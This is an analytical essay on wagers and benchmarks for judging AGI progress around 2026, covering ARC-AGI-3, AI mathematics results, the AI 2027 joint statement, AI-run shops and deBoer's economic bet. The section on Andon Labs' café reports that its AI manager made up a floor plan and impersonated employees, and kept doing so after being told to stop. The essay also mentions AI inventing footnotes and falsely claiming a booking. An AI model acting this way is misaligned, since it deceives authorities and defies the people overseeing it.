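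Some people think the prize tasks set the bar too high. One reader told Marcus at the outset that any of them would go well beyond AGI and that Marcus had probably got a good deal. The research firm Forrester makes a similar objection in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which declares that AGI is here by the firm's own, looser definition.

Marcus and Brundage are open about how hard the list is, describing four tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. Press coverage has lost this distinction. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents the list as a description of what a well-educated adult can do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved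 AGI", but almost no educated adults would meet it either.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

AI made striking progress in mathematics in 2026, which bears on both the discovery task and the formalisation task.

By early July, OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The conjecture concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. A counterexample is a family of arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Mathematicians can check it without knowing anything about the model that found it, so they don't have to rely on OpenAI's claim.

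The second development was on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 in Tier 4. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the score as 97.6% and reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models, but success on FrontierMath isn't one of the bet's ten tasks.

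OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced in September, looks more like a discovery. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had been trying to find out whether the equations can break down. The question is one of the Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of them. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that a swarm of 10,000 agents produced the solution. Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so its decision will come too late for the bet.

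Brundage would struggle to claim this as a paradigm-shifting discovery today. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", although he thinks a serious rewrite could help the field. The cost is also a problem, because OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing and the bet gives $1 million as an example of a modest budget.

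People also guided some of the work. OpenAI began after it heard rumours of an effort at Anthropic, and it took the same broad approach as the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time. The pair had also used a language model, and Buckmaster thought the important thing was how much a mathematician and a model could now do in a month. If mathematicians extract new ideas from OpenAI's proof over the next year, the judges could reasonably be more generous.

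On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. If a proof passes, a person mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians still need to read those results, and one day after the release they had had little time to do so.

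In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI didn't explain how the system works, how it was trained or how often it fails. He thinks the system could be a real step toward AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only where a computer can check the answers.

The missing failure rate matters a great deal for the formalisation task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task's structure, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or within a small amount of extra reading. The AI has to succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would do this only 36% of the time, and it would need a success rate of about 97% for an even chance. OpenAI's model can evidently help produce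 a lot of Lean, but formalising its own proofs is different from formalising other people's.

### What Marcus would have to concede

Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses symbolic world models, which explicitly describe how an environment works in a form that a program can manipulate. In December 2025 he argued that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI still could, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

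Marcus was surprisingly impressed by Astra. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, found that the model wrote a compact symbolic description of each puzzle as it played. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating". He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and predicted many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

But he rejected the claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said at the launch that he believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to the ten tasks as a test.

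Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had also helped to develop a less demanding definition of AGI. The accusation is weak, since he and Brundage published the ten tasks 20 months before Astra came out. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) more justifiably criticises people who dismiss each new result and promise to reconsider everything after the next one, then don't. Marcus has at least written down which tasks he wants to see AI do next.

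If AI does eight of the tasks, Marcus will have to accept that this is strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, because he signed a statement saying so. That would be awkward given what he has written since. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that general intelligence means flexibility in new situations, and that success on a fixed set of tasks isn't enough to establish it. The bet uses a fixed set of tasks, although several do test for novelty because the films, novels and games have to be new. Since Marcus agreed to the list in advance, he couldn't fairly dismiss it afterwards.

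If Marcus lost, he could still deny that language models had succeeded on their own. The terms refer to "AI systems", so if the winning system relied heavily on symbolic models, he could say that he had been right about how to build AGI but wrong about how long it would take. He could also remain sceptical about robots, having predicted that domestic ones would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. The bet does not cover economic growth. Losing would not reassure him about danger either, because he worries about rapid technical progress without major progress on aligning AI with human values.

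### What a loss at seven would show

A win for Brundage would be much stronger evidence than a loss. Suppose the chance of AI doing eight tasks is 60% if general AI exists by the end of 2027 and 2% if it doesn't. Someone who initially put the probability of general AI by then at 10% would raise it to 77% if Brundage won and lower it to 4% if he lost. Someone who started at 50% would move to 97% or 29%, so even after a loss they would still see a substantial chance that general AI had arrived. Barnett's list had the opposite problem, because AI could meet its standard without being dangerous.

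If Brundage lost with seven completed, it would matter a lot which three tasks had failed. If they were the three that name prizes, AI would still be able to follow films and novels, write accurate obituaries and sound legal briefs, learn new games, produce large bug-free programs and formalise proofs. Brundage would have been wrong to be over 90% sure, and his forecast of AI that is superhuman in most respects would look doubtful. But those failures would do little to reassure lawyers or programmers worried about their jobs.

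If AI instead produced a great discovery and a great novel but still made up facts in obituaries, cases in legal briefs and details of film plots, the score would also be seven. That would support Marcus's long-standing complaint that AI is unreliable, and employers would have good reason to keep people checking its work. Both results count the same in the bet, so the judges will need to publish their verdict on each task if others are to learn from it.

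## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Brundage could win his bet without giving Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor any reason to change their minds. The two Princeton computer scientists expect AI to keep getting better at tests and tasks, but they doubt that this will change society quickly. They made this case in their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. That month, another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement about what they all expected for the rest of the decade. Several of its predictions have dates, and Narayanan and Kapoor used it to say what would prove them wrong.

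### Why diffusion sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed society into stages. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Then the products have to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan splits this stage into early adoption, when individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

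Adaptation is usually the slowest part. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, once they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Some organisations barely adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone can see the harm the delay does.

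If they are right, faster research makes little difference. For example, if a technology takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and fifteen to spread, inventing it ten times faster would shorten the whole process from 20 years to 18.2.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a follow-up guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on AI's power are external to the AI. A system can't get a law changed, or gain experience of how customers behave, by improving its own design. This is their answer to the objection that a sufficiently capable AI could do the later work too, by designing the products and reorganising the firms. *AI 2027* predicts that AI research will happen mostly inside a laboratory, where such limits matter less. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the main contrast between the two views as one between superintelligence developed in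 relative isolation and decades of back-and-forth between researchers and users.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important even though they call it "normal". They compare it to electricity in the second sentence of their essay and object to being called sceptics. They deny only that change will be fast and that AI will escape human control. When *AI 2027* asks them what 2027 will look like, they say pretty much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think nobody can usefully see that far.

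The view in "AI as Normal Technology" is hard to test. The essay drew more interest after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood it. The essay had never predicted that AI's abilities would hit a wall, so a weak model didn't support it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt it either. This is consistent, but it rules out most of the evidence that arrives quickly.

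"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions without waiting for AGI. A clear failure would weaken the paper's claim that AI will surpass trained people in relatively few real-world tasks, but not its argument about diffusion.

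### What the two groups agreed on

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they couldn't find any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, which he revised with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The magazine Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

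The authors define "strong AGI" as AI systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, while being faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Before that point, they expect that people whose tasks AI automates will probably be able to move to other tasks, and that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole only modestly, because something else will become the bottleneck. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade.

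| Prediction | How firmly they put it | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2027 or 2028, AI matches or beats experts on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | Possible | Open |
| The same happens even on ARC-AGI, including its third version | Possible | Done, under one of two test conditions |
| At the end of 2029, AI can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | Wouldn't much surprise any of them | Open |
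| Strong AGI doesn't arrive before 2029 | Probable | Open |
| In early 2029, people still do most jobs and AI can't independently discover new science | Probable | Open on jobs, already doubtful on science |

The joint statement says only that it is possible AI will saturate the benchmarks by 2028, so nobody who signed it would have to concede anything if AI failed to. If AI succeeded, Narayanan and Kapoor still wouldn't have to, because they don't think these benchmarks measure what they appear to measure. An AI might fix software bugs in a test better than any programmer and still be unable to replace a programmer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller, especially for tests of AI research.

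The joint statement uses the example of booking a flight because any travel agent can do it. A travel agent might pick a departure time you dislike, but won't send you to London when you asked for Paris. Both sides think that in 2029 an AI might still get lost on the airline's website, fail to book anything and then claim that it had. *AI 2027* expects people to fix such flaws, plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects this to take much longer.

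The prediction about science has held up worst. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came about six months after the statement, and its Navier–Stokes proof followed in September 2026. The authors could say that they didn't mean mathematics when they wrote about science, or that the AI didn't work independently because people chose the problem and paid for the computing. Both defences are reasonable, but few readers in 2025 would have expected the authors to need either so soon.

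The two groups also agree on a good deal of policy. Both say that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that today's systems shouldn't have autonomous control of anything critical. Both want companies to be more open about safety and think rapid, secret progress could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be wrong about speed and still keep much of their advice to governments.

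### How each side could lose

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, by around the end of 2035, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", because they consider their view and *AI 2027* to be complete and incompatible accounts of how technology changes society.

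These terms were set in good faith, but the losing side could still dispute them. A company might build a system that passes every test of strong AGI but keep it in-house, in which case nobody has deployed it. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so they don't think a laboratory could build it in isolation. They have argued elsewhere that we may not know whether someone has built AGI even after the fact. If so, someone will have to decide in 2035 whether their failure condition has been met, and they haven't said who.

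*AI 2027* offers no such condition. Kokotajlo gives a median of 2030 for strong AGI, Lifland 2035 and Larsen 2033. They also think it more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research and reach superintelligence within the next decade. They don't say when they would give up these views. If strong AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that will be consistent with Kokotajlo's forecast, which gave it a 50% chance.

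Lifland and Kokotajlo can still lose credibility if strong AGI is late, and we can estimate how much. Suppose a reader is evenly split between Lifland's view and that of someone who gives strong AGI only a 5% chance by the end of 2035. If it arrives by then, the reader's confidence in Lifland's view should rise from 50% to 91%. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only to 34%, because Lifland himself gave that outcome an even chance. Kokotajlo would lose more because his median is earlier. If he gives a 75% chance by 2035, the reader's confidence in his view would fall to 21% in the same comparison.

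It is therefore a little unfair to blame *AI 2027* for not naming a date by which it would be proved wrong, since a forecast spread over many years can only be discredited gradually. But *AI 2027* could have listed developments it expects on the way to strong AGI, with a probability for each. A reader commenting on the statement asked the right question, which was what observable evidence in the next two or three years would move each side most. An uneventful 2029 won't settle the disagreement, because both groups have said that an uneventful 2029 is likely.

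Both teams wrote that the sooner someone could find measurements to distinguish the future described in AI 2027 from the one in AI as Normal Technology, the better, and that they were still working on such measurements together. Narayanan and Kapoor also planned to turn HAL, their project for comparing AI agents, into a warning system that would detect when agents could do enough to transform a field of work. They consider such abilities necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient.

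### ARC-AGI and Chollet's test for AGI

ARC-AGI is the most demanding benchmark the two groups named. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in 2019 because he thought other tests rewarded memory. A machine can become superhuman at Go by practising Go, but that doesn't make it quick to learn anything else. Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with Mike Knoop, defines AGI in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

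The foundation therefore looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In December 2024 Chollet said we'll know that AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to come up with such tasks.

The original puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns one grid into the other, such as by filling in enclosed shapes, and the player must apply the rule to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds. Between 2020 and early 2024, companies scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best scores stayed around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model reached 76% by reasoning at length before answering, and 88% when OpenAI spent about $20,000 on each puzzle.

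Later scores are harder to interpret because AI companies can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. The foundation thinks this has happened, deliberately or not. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the number code that ARC-AGI uses for colours, although nobody had told it the code or named the test.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 that anyone can play.

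The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. For each level that an AI completes,

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needed 100, it would score 1%, but the foundation stops an AI after five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, and the formula limits how much an AI can gain by using fewer actions than people.

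Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best result listed at the release. If every game had five levels, as in the foundation's worked example, an AI would score about 0.5% by completing, at human speed, only the opening levels of four of the 55 games used for the official ranking. The opening level is a tutorial, which an AI pressing keys at random can sometimes pass.

The exact figure depends on how the foundation sets the human standard. In March it used the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. By late April it was using roughly the median player among those who finished the level, which probably accounts for the higher score. Newer models didn't do much better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

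Humans solve 100% of the games only in the sense that somebody without training can solve each one, and an ordinary player wouldn't finish them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished.

### Two scores for one model

In July 2026 OpenAI argued that the official ARC-AGI-3 test was underrating its models. Software called a harness shows a language model the screen, passes on its moves and determines what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long. With these settings, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first.

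ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses when the model came out in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on the provider's harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves.

The difference has little to do with the model's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the provider's harness, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard one. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

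The foundation had good reason to distrust special software. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness with some of the public games in mind, and it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. But OpenAI's settings provide a working memory for any long task, not a strategy for these games, and the people who set the human standard didn't have to forget everything except their notes after each move. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing one company's model with another's, but 99.9% seems fairer for judging whether AI can learn these games as well as people.

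Astra also played efficiently. In one run on the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, and acknowledges that they did not. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually needs about as many actions as a person does. People are still much cheaper. The foundation paid its testers around $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they finished, whereas Astra cost about $475 a game on the standard harness and $340 on the provider's.

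Chollet had said in advance that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The foundation kept to this and called Astra a "step-function change". In a comment for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, said the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

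The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI. It said it had made clear at the release that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are small, their rules never change and each has a definite end. Real life is more complicated, and you are rarely told that you have won. The foundation also thinks a true AGI ought to succeed on the standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

Chollet will now look for a harder test, but that doesn't change his criterion, which is whether anyone can still find tasks that people do easily and AI can't. It is up to him to find them. The criterion has no deadline, though, and if the next test also lasts only six months, "not yet" will start to sound unconvincing.

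The joint statement said AI might match the best humans even on ARC-AGI-3 by 2027 or 2028. AI arguably did so in 2026, under one set of conditions. Both sides had allowed for this, so the result doesn't favour either.

### Single tasks and ordinary work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, comes closer to paid work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from estate agents to financial advisers, wrote tasks based on their jobs, and graders compared the AI's answers with a professional's. At launch, graders preferred the best models' answers about 40% of the time. By early July 2026, Wiblin reports, they preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

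People graded the original answers, but AI graded the later ones and may favour AI-written answers. Wiblin doesn't think this explains the whole improvement, since less than a year earlier AI graders had preferred the human work. OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), although it defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) observes that models had already caught up with professionals on GDPval's realistic tasks by February, while the economic effects remained muted. This could mean that success on such tasks is not enough to transform the economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that the test leaves out the difficult parts of a job, such as finding out what the client wants.

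The Epoch researcher who wrote the article tried giving three of their own work tasks to AI. One task was for Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty settings. The site worked but lacked some features and showed wrong numbers. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article. After about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that the researcher preferred to start again.

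The third job, copying a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter's website, went worst. Claude's browser extension struggled to copy and paste. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, moved the main text successfully but made up the footnotes. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of doing this job unaided by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The tests used last winter's models, and newer ones may do better, but the failure is very similar to the hypothetical one in the joint statement's example of the flight to Paris.

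Epoch also cites a finding that suggests why. When AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, the tasks it can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter than in the headline figures for software work. At 100 times shorter, a five-hour limit becomes three minutes. If the limit was three minutes in February 2026 and keeps doubling twice a year, AI should complete a fifteen-minute booking in half of its attempts by spring 2027.

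An AI that books flights correctly only half the time is no use to a traveller, however. If a booking takes 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete only 82% of bookings without a mistake. To reach 99%, it needs to get each step right 99.95% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its errors. So AI could well complete most of the bookings it attempts in 2027 and still not be reliable in 2029.

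### Giving AI a business to run

Whole jobs are harder still, because nobody breaks them into tasks first. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, an AI gets $500 and control of a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, negotiate and set prices. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, but the designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000. The best approach involves talking suppliers into almost giving away their stock, then selling only high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Some recent models have also earned less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. Wiblin says the models' main weakness is that they don't stop to work out how to win.

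The AI Village gives groups of AI models computers and real projects. Wiblin lists what they have achieved over a year or two: $2,000 raised for charity, $200 in merchandise sales, 98 newsletter subscribers, 39 participants recruited for an experiment, and a 23-person event in a San Francisco park. He says he wouldn't be proud to have this on his own CV. Earlier models got stuck on false beliefs about what they were doing, and people had to step in. Newer ones do better but spend too long planning.

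AA-Briefcase, released around the start of July 2026, tests AI on a month of work in fields such as product management. The AI has to sort through thousands of disorganised files and satisfy people who want different things. Fable did best and handled many parts of the tasks well, but it met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time. Fable beat professionals almost every time on GDPval, where the work is already broken into tidy pieces, so that evidently makes a large difference.

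The boldest trial comes from Andon Labs, a company that has put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. Mona, the AI that runs the café, hired two baristas and manages them through Slack. It arranged electricity and broadband and dealt with the Swedish authorities. It usually orders the day's food in time, but sometimes misses the deadline, leaving the café with none.

Some of Mona's mistakes are merely funny. It bought 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and after fresh tomatoes spoiled, it ordered tinned ones for the sandwiches. Other mistakes could get a human manager sacked. It made up the floor plan in its application for outdoor seating, and it impersonated an Andon Labs employee while trying to get an alcohol licence. After people caught it and told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

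In about two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Unless it had other income, it spent roughly two and a half times what it took in. Some of that spending must have been the cost of opening, but at the same rate the remaining $2,000 would have lasted about a week.

The San Francisco shop lost more money but also started with more. Its manager, Luna, which runs on Claude, began with $94,000 and had $64,000 after about three months, with most of the difference going on rent. Luna handles daily operations tolerably well, though it has trouble with staff schedules and once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom, then put the extras on sale. It does almost no long-term planning. These figures run to early July 2026, two months before Astra came out.

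Wiblin calls the trials perhaps the only major evidence this year that made him expect slower progress, though he also sees improvement, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He can't tell whether AI is improving faster at messy work or at tidy work. Code gives a model instant feedback to train on, whereas a shopkeeper may wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and may never know. If the gap between tidy and messy work is closing, GDPval was an early warning after all, but if it is widening, AI could keep setting records for years and still be unable to run a shop.

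He says that if the shops start to make a profit and compete successfully with human managers, it "would be a really big update" towards AI that can do entire jobs, and a sign that full AGI is close. This is a better test than most, since customers and landlords don't care about benchmarks, but it still needs a comparison with shops run by people. Most new cafés run by people also close within a few years, so early losses don't prove much, and a shop famous for its AI manager will attract customers out of curiosity. A dozen AI-run shops in ordinary streets doing as well as their neighbours, without publicity, would be more convincing evidence.

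Even that wouldn't mean Narayanan and Kapoor had failed by their own stated test, because a competent AI shopkeeper is far short of strong AGI. But it would seriously challenge their theory. Managing staff, suppliers and licences is just the sort of work they expect to slow AI down, and if AI could do it cheaply, they would have to show that something else was still holding the economy back.

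## The deBoer wager: will the US economy be normal in February 2029?

In February 2026 the American writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. He wants to settle the argument about AI's effects with official statistics, which would eventually show the change if AI learned to run shops and offices cheaply. He wins only if all 17 conditions he listed hold.

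DeBoer is an outspoken sceptic about AI's economic effects. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he complains that almost everyone in the media has accepted wild predictions without material evidence. His rule for claims about AI is "show, don't tell, prove, don't predict". He thinks people who predict the end of work carry the burden of proof, because the safest assumption is that tomorrow will be mostly like today. Alexander was an obvious opponent because he helped write *AI 2027* and takes a strong interest in prediction markets.

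In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's reason for betting on the economy. DeBoer argues that nobody has a scientific definition of AGI, so people can keep changing what counts, whereas economic terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable". If AI is about to revolutionise everything, he says, some of the large economic indicators should rise or fall a lot. His bet therefore doesn't need a panel of judges, which Marcus and Brundage will need for their screenplays and novels. It also means that deBoer could win even if AI does all ten of Marcus's tasks by 2029.

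### Why there is probably no bet

Alexander rejected the date. In a reply quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, he said he expected AGI in the early 2030s and thought it might take a few more years to affect the economy this much. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

This is a counter-offer, though Precariat Musings calls it a conditional acceptance, and deBoer didn't welcome it. In an interview on 18 February he accused AI's boosters of making extravagant claims and retreating to safer ones when pressed. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of the interview, describes the bet as unsettled. There is no sign that the two men agreed on terms afterwards.

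DeBoer's accusation fits some people better than it fits Alexander. On 13 February Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Anyone who believes that should welcome a deadline of February 2029, which allows another 18 months.

Alexander's refusal is unsurprising given his forecasts. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), published in June, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. He also gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. Even if early AGI always led to fast adoption, the chance of both would be at most 25%. One of deBoer's conditions might fail well before AI did half of all knowledge work,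 but an even-odds bet on 2029 still looks poor given Alexander's forecasts.

His counter-offer also has a problem, because "the same bet" can't run for ten years on the same terms. DeBoer's terms cap productivity growth at 20% over three years. Over a decade, 20% is only 1.8% a year, and American productivity has been growing faster than that since 2019. DeBoer would lose even if growth were ordinary, so they would have to negotiate new limits for 2036.

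### Seventeen conditions

The table lists the conditions with a recent official figure, plus the one about occupations, which has caused the most argument. The last column gives each condition's chance of holding, according to traders in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*.

| DeBoer wins only if | Latest figure | Traders' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment is 18% or lower | 4.0% (November 2026) | 89% |
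| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force | Above 80.7% (November 2026) | 87% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | Growing at 4.3% a year (third quarter of 2026) | 86% |
| Productivity grows by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 2.1% (year to the third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Inflation averages between −2% and 18% a year | 3.7% (year to September 2026) | 89% |
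| Employment in professional and business services falls by no more than 35% | Up 17,000 jobs in November 2026 | 87% |
| No occupational category loses half its jobs | Depends on what counts as a category | 71% |

No figure in the table is near its limit. The unemployment rate comes from Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). The 80.7% in Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) is the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs, and participation must be higher because it also counts people looking for work. El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) quotes the GDP figure from the White House economist Kevin Hassett. The figures for productivity, inflation and professional services come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), Richter's *Signs Pile up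 of a Solid and Tightening Labor Market* (2026) and IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026).

The other ten conditions cover companies, pay and inequality:

- The S&P 500 share index stays between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level.
- Its five largest companies make up no more than 65% of its value.
- The median profit margin of the Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35%.
- Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers falls by no more than 45%.
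- The median wage in computing and mathematical jobs falls by no more than 60% after inflation.
- Graduates earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school education.
- The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one household has everything, is below 0.60.
- The top 1% receive less than 35% of income.
- The top 0.1% hold less than 30% of wealth.
- Median household income falls by no more than 40% relative to the mean.

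The limits are easier to judge as yearly rates. For GDP,

1.35^(1/3) − 1 = 10.5% a year

The United States has had three such years only while recovering from the Great Depression in the 1930s and while arming for the Second World War. The lower limit, a fall of 30%, works out to a decline of about 11% a year for three years. In the Depression, output fell by roughly a quarter over four years.

Productivity growth of 20% in three years is 6.3% a year. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019 and 1.5% over the 12 years before that. AI would therefore have to almost triple the recent rate. Share prices would have to rise by 48% a year. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020, so it has exceeded deBoer's limit only in the Depression.

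### What counts as an occupation

Traders think the condition on occupations is the most likely to fail. DeBoer wrote that no single "occupational category", as the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the term, would lose half its jobs, but the official classification has several levels. These range from 23 major groups, such as healthcare support, to more than 800 detailed occupations, including interpreters and translators, whom one trader described as very vulnerable to AI.

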